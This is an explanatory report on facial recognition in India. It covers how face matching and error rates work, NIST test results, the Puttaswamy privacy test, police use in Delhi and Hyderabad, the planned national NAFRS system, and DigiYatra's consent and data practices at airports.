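# Facial recognition in Indian policing and airports: NAFRS, DigiYatra and the privacy challenges

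## How face matching works and the privacy test set in 2017

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to confirm that people are who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Since about 2018 Indian police forces, airports and the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), the Home Ministry agency that runs the national police databases, have adopted it, although Parliament has passed no statute specifically for it. Police and government defend the systems as a way to find suspects and missing people and to shorten airport queues. Citizens and campaign groups say that scanning faces on this scale breaches the right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2017 in *Puttaswamy*. In December 2026 the Court had a case before it about the use of facial recognition at protests at Jantar Mantar, a site in central Delhi. Much of the argument depends on how often the software is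 wrong and on what the Court meant when it required a "law".

### From a face to a match

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face matching software. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on that work, describes how the software compares two photographs. The software first detects and aligns the face in one photograph. A neural network then computes a face template, a list of numbers that represents the face. The software does the same with the second photograph, compares the two templates and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches the similarity threshold, which the operator sets, the system treats the two faces as the same person's.

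Developers choose their own scales for the score, some running from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. None of these scores gives the probability of a match, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Grother's talk gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.41, a strong match on its scale, while a 2014 algorithm from NEC scored it at 0.56, which was too low to count as a match. The 80% threshold that Delhi Police uses is also a point on a developer's scale, and does not mean that four in five matches are right.

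Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares a person's face with one stored image of whoever they claim to be. An airport gate does this when it compares a passenger with the photograph from an identity document. Identification, or 1:N matching, compares a face with many stored images (N of them) to find out who the person is. Identification is harder because the software has to give a low score to every wrong person in the database, and one error is enough to produce a false match.

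Police can run an identification search in two ways. After a crime, an investigator with a photograph of a suspect may set no threshold and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight. If the suspect is not in the database, all eight are wrong, and only further investigation can clear them. With a live camera, the system compares each passing face with a watchlist of stored faces and raises an alert only when a similarity score reaches a threshold. The threshold is necessary because nobody could review eight candidates for every passer-by.

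To check whether a passer-by is on the watchlist, the system must detect that person's face, compute a template and compare it with the list. It must do this for unlisted people too, because it cannot distinguish them from listed people without the comparison. An operator may delete templates that do not match within moments and store only the alerts, which limits what the police hold afterwards, but the system has still processed every face in view that was clear enough to detect.

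In the last step, a person compares the two images and decides whether to act. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because, by Grother's account, software now far outperforms people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at a population they do not know. People are still better with faces they know well, and at ruling someone out by a small feature that appears in only one image. Reviewing the results of a face search is also unusually hard because the software has already picked out the lookalikes. In the United States, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches had pointed to them.

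### False matches, missed matches and a worked example

A false match occurs when the system links images of two different people, and a missed match occurs when it fails to link two images of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more of the people it is looking for, while lowering it has the opposite effect. No setting eliminates both errors, so the operator must choose a threshold based on which error it would rather accept.

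In an invented example, 10,000 people walk past a camera in a public place, and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,980, or about 10 people. The police receive about 28 alerts, and roughly 64% of them are right. If only 2 listed people were in the crowd and the system found both, it would still wrongly flag about 10 bystanders, so only 2 of the 12 alerts would be right. The table adds two more invented cases, in which the operator moves the threshold.

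| Invented case | Listed people present | Found | Bystanders flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 18 | about 10 (0.1%) | 64% |
| Few listed people | 2 | 2 | about 10 (0.1%) | 17% |
| Lower threshold | 20 | 19 | about 100 (1%) | 16% |
| Higher threshold | 20 | 15 | about 1 (0.01%) | 94% |

The software is equally good in both rows, but the second row has fewer people to find. Real police searches are closer to the second row. As NIST points out, nearly everyone who passes the camera in a watchlist search is unlisted, and false matches harm these bystanders. A police force can therefore truthfully report that its system wrongly flags only one person in a thousand even when most of its alerts are wrong.

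The length of the watchlist matters too. If the software makes a false match in a single comparison with probability FMR (the false match rate), and a search consists of N independent comparisons, the chance that an unlisted person triggers at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when that product is small.

Grother applies this to a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that falsely matches one pair in a million. Each innocent visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about 5 false alarms. A list of 5,000 would produce about 50, unless the casino raised its threshold and accepted more misses. Some newer search algorithms keep the number of false alarms roughly constant as the list grows, so a buyer has to test the specific product.

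### What the NIST tests have found

The best software is now very accurate on good photographs. Grother said in June 2026 that a face search succeeds every time if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the person's photograph in the database is not too old, and the image has not been manipulated and has only limited quality problems. When Grother placed a 2004 portrait among portraits of 12 million other people, algorithms found it using much later photographs, including one in full profile. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave NEC's algorithm a miss rate of 0.15% in NIST's 1:N test that year, at a fixed rate of false alarms. The rankings keep changing, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced top results in the latest round in August 2026.

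Face matching is harder for street cameras because of the conditions in which they capture images. Grother shows that when a face occupies only a few dozen pixels, software can give a high similarity score to two different people, so a poor image can produce false matches as well as misses. Turning the head away from the camera raises both kinds of error. A high ranking on visa and border photographs is therefore decent evidence of how well software will work at an airport gate, but much weaker evidence of how well it will work with a camera on a pole above a crowd.

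Accuracy also differs between groups of people. NIST's large study of the subject, NISTIR 8280, dates from 2019 and is too old to describe current products. It used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US government databases, and NIST said at the time that none came from video surveillance. In its December 2025 summary, NIST still finds the same broad pattern, with leading algorithms generally making more false matches among Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, though there are exceptions. The gaps in missed matches are much smaller.

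Misses and false matches also have different causes. Misses come largely from bad photography, such as under-exposure of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height. False match rates vary between groups even when the images are excellent, and one reason NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (2025) gives is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Better software can reduce this disparity, which better cameras will not fix. In one result NIST highlights, East Asian women drew about 200 times as many false matches as East European women, while in another the rate stayed within three times the East European figure.

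NIST's 1:N test includes a South Asian group of about 127,500 people, which pools India with neighbours such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal. Its 1:1 results are more specific. In results for one 2023 algorithm that Grother presented, two different India-born men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched about once in 3,700 comparisons, against about once in 24,000 for Polish-born men of the same age at the same threshold. At those rates, the formula above implies that an unlisted man checked against a watchlist of 500 such men would trigger a false match about 13% of the time in the Indian case and 2% in the Polish one. No operator would run a live camera at that setting, but one who had tuned the threshold on European faces and then installed the system in Delhi could expect several times the planned number of false alerts. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest rate of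 false alarms. These numbers describe one algorithm, working on portraits from applications to US authorities, and country of birth is a crude label for a population as varied as India's.

### *Puttaswamy* and the meaning of "law"

The 2017 case grew out of a challenge to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, by K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge. The government argued that the Constitution contained no right to privacy. Inforrm (2017) traces that argument to two earlier decisions, *M.P. Sharma* by eight judges and *Kharak Singh* by a majority of a smaller bench. Only a larger bench could overrule *M.P. Sharma*, so nine judges heard the question. On 24 August 2017, in six opinions, they held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right, protected both by Article 21's guarantee of life and personal liberty and by the other fundamental rights.

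Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of the nine judges, added that people do not surrender their privacy just by being in a public place. This answers the simplest defence of street cameras, that anyone may look at a face in public. The right is not absolute. Northeastern University School of Law's *Supreme Court of India Declares Privacy Is a Fundamental Right* (2017) lists the three requirements in Chandrachud's opinion for any state intrusion: a law must justify it, it must pursue a legitimate state aim, and the means must be proportionate to that aim. These requirements form the *Puttaswamy* test. Counsel supporting the petitioners had proposed a fourth, procedural guarantees against abuse. Nariman (2017) records the proposal in a separate opinion, and Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul adopted it in another.

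Few people dispute that catching criminals is a legitimate aim, so challengers to police systems tend to start with the first requirement. They argue that "law" means a statute, or at least rules made under one, and not an internal police order or a government tender. The text of Article 21 supports them, since it allows the state to deprive a person of liberty only by a "procedure established by law", and Chandrachud took the first requirement directly from those words. *Kharak Singh* gives them stronger support. The Court overruled its denial of a general right to privacy in 2017, but the judges in that case had also struck down night-time police visits to a suspect's home because the police regulations behind the visits were only executive instructions and so not "law". Requiring a statute also has a practical benefit, because legislators debate it in public and can write limits into it,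 while a department can change its own order overnight.

The government's best reply is that police already have statutory powers to prevent and investigate crime, and need no new Act to use a new tool for that work. It can also cite the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 (the Identification Act), which governs whose biometrics police may take and keep, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act), a general data protection law. *Puttaswamy* did not settle how specific a law has to be.

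### What the Aadhaar judgment added

The Supreme Court of India ruled on Aadhaar itself on 26 September 2018 in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), applying what the headnote calls the "three fold test". The majority opinion, Sikri (2018), set out proportionality in four steps: the measure must have a legitimate goal, be a suitable means of reaching it, have no less restrictive alternative that would work equally well, and not affect the person out of proportion to the benefit. On this basis the majority upheld Aadhaar for welfare benefits, although it accepted that enrolment was in effect compulsory for anyone who wanted them. It struck down a rule that tied bank accounts to Aadhaar as disproportionate. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act.

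The judgment supports both sides on what counts as "law". The majority quashed the telecom department's circular of 23 March 2017, which ordered mobile numbers to be linked to Aadhaar, because no law backed it. That reasoning is close to the argument against police systems that rest on executive orders. But Aadhaar itself ran as an executive scheme from 2009 to 2016, and the Court accepted that the later Act validated enrolments from those years. Firstpost's *Aadhaar verdict live updates* (2018) carried a comment on the day of the verdict that the meaning of a valid law still needed clarifying.

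The majority was stricter about keeping data. According to India Legal's *Aadhaar verdict*, it allowed records of authentication (proving one's identity through Aadhaar) to be kept for only six months, struck down a provision for archiving them for five years, and rejected the existing rule on storing metadata about transactions. It also struck down section 33(2), which had allowed data to be disclosed in the interest of national security when an official directed it. A police force that stores face templates indefinitely would have trouble reconciling that with the judgment, though the Court was ruling on Aadhaar's regulations and set no general time limit. Deleting templates can also be technically difficult. Some fast search systems link their templates in a single structure, and NIST cautions that removing one person from it may not be simple.

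## Police systems in Delhi and Hyderabad and the national database, from 2018

Delhi Police obtained facial recognition to search for missing children and soon began using it on footage of riots. Police in Hyderabad photograph people in the street and compare the pictures with national police records. The NCRB has planned a single search system to be shared by every police station in the country. These projects rest on general police powers or executive decisions, so they are open to challenge under the first requirement of the *Puttaswamy* test.

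### Delhi: from missing children to riot suspects

According to the Delhi High Court's order in *Sadhan Haldar versus The State NCT of Delhi & Ors* (2018), Haldar's 13-year-old daughter disappeared in July 2014, and he petitioned the court in 2017. Early in 2018 the court told the police to try a private company's face matching software on missing children for two weeks because, according to Deccan Herald, the central government could not say when its own software would be ready. In April the police ran the software on about 45,000 children, and Identity Week reported that within four days it had recognised 2,930 of them as missing.

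The police soon gave the court a much worse account of the software, putting its accuracy at 2% in 2018 and calling it "not good", according to *Explained*, by Tripathi and Jain, who worked for the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi. *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), a Pulitzer Center investigation carried out with the Indian news site The Wire, reports that the figure was below 1% by 2019 and that the Ministry of Women and Child Development acknowledged that the system could not reliably tell boys from girls. In January 2019 the judges learned that the software had not helped to solve any missing-child cases. More than 5,000 children who had disappeared over three years were still untraced, and the judges called the result "most unacceptable", India TV reported.

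The published accounts do not define "accuracy", so it is hard to reconcile the 2% figure with the 2,930 children in four days. Perhaps the April figure counted matches the software proposed, and few of them led to a family. In any case, the police had good reason to doubt the product by early 2019.

Delhi Police bought the technology for criminal investigations as well as for finding missing children. Pulitzer Center's *Looking Back at the Camera* (2025) draws on tender documents for two systems, one fixed and one portable, which the force bought in March 2018 for about 10.3 million rupees (some $120,000). Innefu Labs, an Indian company, made the software. The documents list two purposes: matching missing people with unidentified people, and comparing photographs from investigations with criminal dossiers. Critics call the later police use "function creep", the gradual spread of a tool beyond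 its original purpose. The term is fair if the original purpose is what the court had asked for, but the purchase documents included criminal investigation from the start.

In December 2019 Delhi Police used facial recognition on a political crowd. Officers had routinely filmed protests in the city against the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, which eased the path to citizenship for several religious groups but not Muslims. The Indian Express reported that the police built a set of faces from this footage and used it to screen people at a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A camera at the metal detectors captured each person's face, and a control room compared it with the set within five seconds. One of the police categories was "rabble-rousers and miscreants", which they had not formally defined. On 28 December the Internet Freedom Foundation sent a legal notice asking the home ministry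 and Delhi Police to stop.

Two months later, riots in north-east Delhi killed at least 53 people. The home minister, Amit Shah, told the lower house of Parliament in March 2020 that the software had identified 1,100 people, and told the upper house a day later that it had identified 1,922. Shah said the police had searched driving licence and voter ID photographs but no Aadhaar data, according to Onmanorama's *Delhi riots* (2020). Those records cover ordinary adults, so on this account the police searched far beyond people with a criminal record.

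The police later gave a narrower account in a 2022 reply under the Right to Information (RTI) Act, naming only photographs of convicts and dossier photographs held under the Identification of Prisoners Act, 1920. They refused to give a full list of databases. Aakansha Saxena, an academic involved in training Delhi officers, told The Wire that the systems are linked to Aadhaar and driving licence records. These three accounts conflict, and no outside body has audited the system to establish which is right.

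### How the riot cases ended

The best-documented use of the software is in the prosecution over the death of Ratan Lal, a police head constable. The investigating officer told The Wire that facial recognition and video enhancement tools had identified all the accused. According to a defence lawyer, the police matched frames from street cameras near the scene against people in three short private videos of the violence. This is harder than searching a mugshot database, because neither image is taken under controlled conditions.

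One of the accused, called Ali in the investigation, spent more than four and a half years in jail before a court granted him bail. His lawyer says the stone-thrower in the video stands far from the camera, in profile, and wears different clothes from the man in the street footage. The police held no identification parade, in which a witness tries to pick the suspect out of a line of similar people. According to the investigation, they arrested Ali and another man solely on face matches. The officer's statement partly supports this, but the claim that there was no other evidence comes mainly from defence lawyers, and the police did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. By mid-2025, 27 of the 29 accused were on bail and one had been discharged. In several cases, judges left the reliability of the footage to be decided at trial.

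Most of the riot prosecutions decided so far have failed. BBC's *Five years since deadly Delhi riots, many police cases are falling apart* examined 126 decided cases out of 758 and found that more than 80% had ended in acquittal or discharge and 20 in conviction. Hindutva Watch, an advocacy site, cites a March 2026 police reply to an RTI request that lists 386 people acquitted in 109 cases and 51 convicted in 22. Another 249 cases were still under investigation six years after the riots.

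These results do not measure the software's error rate. The BBC attributes the failures to witnesses who turned hostile or did not support the prosecution, and The Wire reports an Indian Express finding that judges cited fabricated evidence, fictitious witnesses or similar misconduct in at least 17 cases. But a senior officer said in ThePrint's *4 yrs since Delhi riots* that the investigations were meticulous and used scientific methods. Judging the software would require knowing which cases depended on a face match and how they ended.

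The Pulitzer Center investigation says that the police acknowledged using facial recognition in "over 750 cases", which would be nearly all of them. But the phrase comes from the Internet Freedom Foundation's question, as the Central Information Commission's *Anushka Jain vs Delhi Police* (2022) shows. A "yes" to that question does not mean that a match solved each case, or even helped much.

### What an 80% match means

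The police disclosed their similarity threshold only after a long dispute. In October 2020, Anushka Jain of the Internet Freedom Foundation asked for the system's accuracy rates and databases. The police refused, citing "section 8(d)" of the RTI Act, which does not exist. In July 2022 the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals under the Act, ordered the police to give a proper answer. It said the section they had probably meant, on trade secrets and commercial confidence, also gave them no reason to withhold the information.

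On 25 July the police replied that they treat matches above 80% similarity as positive and those below 80% as "false positive" results that need "corroborative evidence". The Economic Times reported this as 80% accuracy, a mistake that Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* pointed out. A score of 80 on the developer's scale also does not imply the "20% margin of error" suggested by a critic quoted in National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused*.

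The number of false matches depends on how many photographs the police search and how often two different people score above 80% on images like those the police use. The reply is consistent with a false match rate at that threshold of either one pair in a million or one in 10,000. If the police search 100,000 photographs for someone who is not among them, the lower rate gives about a 10% chance of a false match. The higher rate produces about ten wrong people, all of whom the police will treat as positive.

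Critics often cite a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, in which Amazon's Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with arrest photographs at a match threshold of 80%. The result is suggestive, but it cannot give an error rate for Delhi because Amazon and Innefu score matches on different scales. Innefu advertises 99.7% accuracy, but the police did not give The Wire any accuracy figure despite several RTI requests.

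The police also treat lower scores oddly. A result below the threshold is ordinarily a non-match, but they leave it open for further investigation, so a weak resemblance may still bring someone under suspicion. Tripathi and Jain worry about people who look alike because they belong to the same extended family or community. If only weaker results need corroboration, the reply implies that the police can rely on stronger ones without it.

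The missing error rate will matter more as the police connect more cameras. In February 2025 Delhi Police told The Wire that it had installed 6,630 cameras across 50 police station areas, under a contract that makes facial recognition available on 10% of the cameras. The Week's *Facial recognition system part of safe city project for Delhi* (2025) reports that a minister told Parliament that August that Delhi's Safe City project, approved by the home ministry, would also put facial recognition on selected cameras to monitor suspects and criminals.

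### NAFRS, the planned national system

In June 2019 the NCRB invited bids for the Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS), later called the National Automated Facial Recognition System (NAFRS). Biometric Update's *India issues RFP for national biometric facial recognition system* describes a central web application that every police station could use. An officer would photograph someone in the field and send the picture to the local station, which would search the national database. The system would also check faces from CCTV cameras against a blacklist and raise an alert if one matched.

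The tender specified capacity for 2,500 simultaneous users and 10 million images at launch, expandable to 50 million images. According to a news report reproduced in Chinmaya IAS's *National repository of photographs mooted*, the initial plan was for about 15 million photographs of "criminals", more than the launch capacity. *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System*, from the Internet Freedom Foundation's Panoptic tracking project, gives an estimated budget of 3.08 billion rupees. Biometric Update gives the same sum for a separate proposal for handheld police devices, so the figure is somewhat uncertain.

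The planned sources went well beyond criminal records. They included passports, prison records, a government portal for missing children and the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), the national network of police records. The tender also included any other image database available to the police or another "entity", which set almost no limit on the sources. It did not mention Aadhaar.

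The Internet Freedom Foundation sent a legal notice objecting that no statute authorised or regulated the system. In reply, the government relied on a Cabinet note from 2009, the year it launched CCTNS. Carnegie Endowment (2020) objects that a Cabinet note is a procedural document, not law. That objection seems strong given the Supreme Court's reasoning about the telecom circular in the Aadhaar case. The government's better argument is that NAFRS would only help police search records they already hold lawfully.

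That argument depends on which records the system uses. In March 2020 G. Kishan Reddy, a junior home minister, told the upper house that the government had approved the system. He assured members that it would use police records, that only law enforcement agencies would have access, and that it would not violate privacy (Rajya Sabha, *Automated facial recognition system*, 2020). But the tender in force at the time listed passport photographs.

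The NCRB withdrew that tender on 22 June 2020 and issued a revised one, which ruled out installing CCTV cameras or connecting to existing ones. This met a central objection, but other changes made the system's scope less clear. The revised tender replaced the list of named sources with "dynamic police databases", added images and videos from crime scenes as an input, and dropped the references to international technical standards. It also required the system to work with undefined "crime analytics solutions", which Panoptic fears could bring CCTV footage back in. Bids were first due in August 2019, and the tenth postponement moved the deadline to 27 August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Bids for India’s national biometric facial recognition system pushed back*.

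It is unclear whether NAFRS is in operation. Biometric Update's *India considers nationwide facial recognition network for airports* stated in June 2026 that India "already operates" it, but gave no official source. The article also says that Delhi Police has used NAFRS in public order operations, but this may refer to the separate software that Delhi Police bought in 2018. Older sources suggest that NAFRS had not yet been built. A Ministry of Home Affairs web page, apparently written in 2021, lists it under future plans, and Fortune (2022) reported in December of that year that the NCRB was still seeking to build it. The system may have launched since then, but without official confirmation, or a figure for photographs held or searches run, the trade report is weak evidence that it has.

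Much of what such a system would need already exists. CCTNS software runs in all 17,798 police stations counted in a March 2026 government table from PIB, the official press bureau. The Wire has reported that the NCRB is also building a database under the Identification Act that can keep photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of arrested people and convicts for up to 75 years. The ministry's page says it also plans to connect CCTNS to passport, vehicle and driving licence databases, which would make the promise to use only "police records" much harder to keep.

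### Hyderabad's street checks and S.Q. Masood's petition

Police in Telangana, the state whose capital is Hyderabad, have been able to search CCTNS by face since 2018. An officer uses the TSCOP app on a tablet or phone to photograph someone, and the software compares the face with those of arrested, convicted, wanted and missing people.

In May 2021, two police officers stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, and his father-in-law as they rode home on a scooter through a largely Muslim neighbourhood. In The Record's *Meet the man who sued an Indian state over police facial recognition*, Masood says the officers told both men to remove their pandemic masks. He asked why they wanted a picture, but they didn't answer and photographed the two men with the scooter and its number plate. About a dozen officers were stopping riders in the same way. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, dates the stop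 to May 2019, but the pandemic masks suggest that 2021 is correct.

Masood sent the police commissioner a legal notice that month and received no reply. He then petitioned the Telangana High Court, in December 2021 according to The Record. In January 2022 the court issued notice to the state, requiring it to respond. The petition argued that no valid law authorised the police to use the technology and that they had shown no probable cause for using it. It also argued that errors which fall more heavily on marginalised groups violate the right to equality under Article 14. Masood had to rely on news reports for much of this because the authorities had refused his RTI requests. He asked the court to ban the technology and to suspend its use during the case.

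The police answered in an affidavit by the city's commissioner, C.V. Anand. MediaNama, which reviewed the affidavit, reports that Anand called the system a standalone tool for identifying suspects, habitual offenders and missing people. He said officers used it only on people who were moving suspiciously or were likely to be involved in a crime, and not "covertly and non-consensually". He also said the system had no mechanism for mass tracking and no standing link to the CCTV network, though officers could match camera footage in particular cases. He mentioned safeguards against misuse but did not explain them. The previous December, he had told reporters that Hyderabad police did not use facial recognition because it "amounts to human rights violation".

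The affidavit cited as legal authority section 149 of the Code of Criminal Procedure (on preventing serious offences), the Identification of Prisoners Act, 1920, and the Identification Act that replaced it in 2022. It also said that Covid rules had required checks in 2021. Section 149 is the best of these arguments because it does not depend on an arrest. The two identification laws help less. The Internet Freedom Foundation reads the 1920 Act as allowing police to photograph people who have been arrested or convicted, and Masood was neither. The 2022 Act did not exist when the officers stopped him. Both laws may justify keeping the photographs in the database, but that does not settle what legal power allows an officer to photograph a passer-by and search the database.

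It is unclear whether the High Court has since decided the petition. The suspension Masood asked for is evidently not in force, because the police have expanded the system. MK, in *Telangana DGP launches CID portal, jail-release tracker and face-recognition app*, reports that in October 2026 Anand, by then head of the state police, launched mobile apps that search more than 980,000 photographs and return a match in about 15 seconds. The police announced this search time but no error rate. If the software falsely matched one in a million pairs of faces, about 62% of searches for people not in the database would return a false match. At one in a billion, about 0.1% would.

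Hyderabad is also moving beyond photographs of individual suspects. The city's current police commissioner, V.C. Sajjanar, said that new command vehicles will count crowds, identify offenders in them by face and report to a control unit (Farooq, 2026, *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*). This requires software to process bystanders' faces too, which is hard to reconcile with the affidavit's account of a tool used only on suspects.

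### The police case and its critics

India has few police officers for its population, and no officer could compare a photograph with hundreds of thousands of others by hand. A national search could also match a body found in one state with a missing person report in another. The NCRB and the home ministry cited such uses, along with identifying criminals, in their case for NAFRS. These uses are probably the easiest to defend, since the person either cannot give a name or may want to be found.

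There is still little evidence that the software achieves this. Delhi Police traced 180,805 missing people over a decade by all methods, according to India TV (2026). Officials gave facial recognition part of the credit but did not say how many people it found. In a later case about a man missing since February 2023, the Delhi High Court asked the police whether they had any AI software for tracing missing people, years after it had ordered the trial.

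Shah has argued that police "must be empowered to use scientific methods" and that privacy objections should not stop them, as Scroll.in reported. This argument is more persuasive if police treat a match only as a lead. Under a 2024 manual from the Bureau of Police Research and Development, a home ministry body, investigators should run riot suspects' pictures through facial recognition for leads and hold identification parades without delay. The Wire examined court documents covering at least 50 accused people and found no parade for any of them. Facial recognition takes up one of the 2,620 teaching periods in the national syllabus for new sub-inspectors. An officer does choose from the software's candidates, but these findings give little reason to rely on that human check.

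Asaduddin Owaisi, an opposition leader, warned Parliament in 2020 that the software could implicate innocent people in the riot cases. Shah replied that it sees only the face, not faith or clothes, according to The Quint's *Facial Recognition Tech Identified 1,100 Rioters*. Even if the software were equally accurate for every group, the police would still decide where to point the cameras. Jai Vipra's research for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi think tank, found more police stations per resident in the government district and in areas where Muslims make up a larger share of the population. People in heavily watched areas pass more cameras, so the software has more chances to misidentify them.

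## DigiYatra, the NITI Aayog paper and the data protection law, 2018 to 2026

DigiYatra lets air passengers pass airport checkpoints using facial recognition. The Ministry of Civil Aviation issued a policy for it in 2018, and the first airports opened it to passengers in December 2022. In principle, passengers choose whether to have their faces scanned, unlike the people police photograph on the streets of Hyderabad. Parliament has passed no statute for the scheme, so its legality depends heavily on whether passengers really consent.

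### From enrolment to deletion

A passenger installs the app and logs in with a mobile number and a one-time password. According to the Digi Yatra Foundation's *Digi Yatra Privacy Policy* (2024), they then give their Aadhaar number and take a selfie, which the software compares with their Aadhaar photograph. If the two match, the app creates a "verifiable credential", a digital record of identity that an airport can check. The credential includes the selfie and stays on the phone. The system deletes the Aadhaar photograph at once. Children can enrol only on a phone that already holds an adult's profile.

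Before each trip, the passenger uploads a boarding pass and agrees to send it and the credential to the departure airport. Cameras at the terminal entrance, security check and boarding gate compare the passenger's face with the selfie. If the match fails, staff check the documents by hand.

This is verification as long as the gate compares the passenger's face with a single selfie, which it can select if, for instance, the passenger also scans the boarding pass. A gate that uses only the face has to search the selfies of everyone who has shared one with the airport. That is technically a small identification search, although everyone in the set has enrolled.

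The airport may keep the credential for up to 24 hours after departure. Passengers can delete the copy on their phone at any time by removing the credential or uninstalling the app, but this does not delete the copy already sent to the airport.

The foundation overstates its case when it says it has no central store of personal data and cannot tell who has used the service. Under its own policy, the central platform keeps boarding pass data for 14 days as a transaction log and the mobile number until the user logs out. The policy elsewhere classifies both as personally identifiable information. The narrower claim that the foundation keeps no face data may well be true. The ministry also cites audits by firms approved by CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency.

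DigiYatra had nearly 5 million users in April 2024, according to Outlook Business' *Digi Yatra App Has Always Been Under Our Full Control*, and covered 24 airports by that September. Both figures have probably risen since. In November 2026 the ministry began trials for international passengers at seven airports, with a wider rollout planned for 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Digi Yatra trials for international flyers begin at 7 airports* (2026). The trials are for Indian citizens with e-passports on selected Air India and IndiGo flights. Passengers enrol by reading the passport's chip with a phone and taking a selfie, but must still carry their documents, according to Prokerala's *Digi Yatra trials for international passengers begin at 7 airports* (2026).

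### Who runs it

The Digi Yatra Foundation is a non-profit company set up in 2019. The state-owned Airports Authority of India holds 26% of its shares. The companies that run the Delhi, Mumbai, Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Cochin airports hold the other 74%, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Digi Yatra FRT Data* (2024), a reply to the upper house of Parliament.

The Ministry of Civil Aviation says the RTI Act does not cover the foundation. It told MediaNama this in 2023, according to The Wire's *Digi Yatra not under RTI as run by a private non-profit body*, and repeated it to Parliament in *Digi Yatra Central Ecosystem* (2024), citing the foundation's non-profit status. That reason is weak, because the Act also covers non-profits that the government controls or substantially finances. The private airports' majority holding in the foundation is a better argument. In any case, citizens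 can use the Act to question Delhi Police about facial recognition, but not the foundation that runs it at airports.

In April 2024, a dispute over a former technology supplier, Dataevolve Solutions, raised doubts about who controlled the app and its data. The foundation replied that the app had always been under its full control. The scheme's defenders also repeated that the data is only on the passenger's phone, as Rediff's *Digi Yatra App* reported. If the design works as described, the supplier would have had no central collection of faces to take. But whoever controls an app's code decides what it sends from the phone, so it was fair to ask who controlled it. Access Now, a digital rights group, objected that a body controlled by five airports was running facial recognition "without restraint".

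### Consent at the airport gate

According to The India Forum's *Digi Yatra*, the ministry has said many times that DigiYatra is voluntary, including in replies to RTI requests that the Internet Freedom Foundation made in August 2023. *DigiYatra Overview*, a document on the website of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, says passengers can opt in or out at any point in their journey.

SFLC.in, a digital rights group, wrote to the ministry and the aviation regulator, the DGCA, about enrolment practices at airports that made DigiYatra mandatory in effect. In August 2024 Jawhar Sircar, a member of the upper house, asked why passengers "are made to go through it, without consent". The minister replied that DigiYatra was purely voluntary and that the government had publicised this widely, including at airports. That reply did not address the complaint, which was about what staff do when a passenger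 reaches the gate. Earlier that year the previous minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, had been more direct, saying that airports must have a passenger's consent before a kiosk captures their face, Business Standard reported. The complaints do not show how often staff break that rule.

Much of the legal case for DigiYatra depends on valid consent. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a discussion paper from the central government's policy think tank, warns that the scheme must satisfy the *Puttaswamy* test if it becomes mandatory in any way. The test's requirement of a "law" would be hard to meet, because the scheme rests on a ministry policy and a DGCA circular of April 2022. The ministry could argue that aviation law gives the regulator enough power, but it has preferred to rely on consent.

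### What security agencies could obtain

The same paper highlights two clauses in the March 2021 version of the ministry's DigiYatra policy. One allows airports to share passenger data with any security agency or other government agency under whatever protocols exist at the time. The other requires the system to be able to change its deletion settings "based on security requirements". Officials could therefore change the 24-hour limit, which no statute fixes.

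According to DT Next, the ministry has said that no other entity can use the data because it is encrypted. Encryption protects the data from outsiders, but the airport must be able to read the selfie to match it. The airport could therefore hand the selfie over during the 24 hours, or later if the setting changed. The clauses show that this is possible, but they are not evidence that any agency has obtained a passenger's facial data.

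After reports that tax officials would use DigiYatra data to find evaders, the Income Tax Department said there was no move to do so "as of now", according to Asianet Newsable's *What is DigiYatra?* The DigiYatra Foundation's chief executive called the reports unfounded.

### NITI Aayog's advice

NITI Aayog published its paper in November 2022 as a draft for public comment. Greater Kashmir's *NITI Aayog seeks clarity from Govt on Digi Yatra data privacy* gives the release date as 2 November. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy helped write the paper. It is only advisory, but the petitioners in the Jantar Mantar case have since relied on it.

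NITI Aayog was involved in developing DigiYatra, the system it was assessing. In 2021 the foundation had asked it to find a start-up to develop the system. NITI Aayog set up an expert committee and ran a competition with the foundation and Amazon Web Services. Entrants received 11,157 images of 1,000 people, some of them disguised, to train and test their software.

The paper sorts uses of facial recognition into two groups. Non-security uses confirm a person's identity for a service, such as unlocking a phone or boarding a plane. They mostly involve verification, and people usually consent. Security uses include criminal investigations, searches for missing people and crowd monitoring. They mostly involve identification and do not depend on consent, and a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. NITI Aayog treats live scanning as riskier than searching images after a crime, and accepts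 that the categories are not strictly separate.

It lists seven risks in the design of the systems:

- errors caused by poor images or changes in a face
- bias from unrepresentative training data
- poorly trained operators
- deliberate tampering with images
- data breaches
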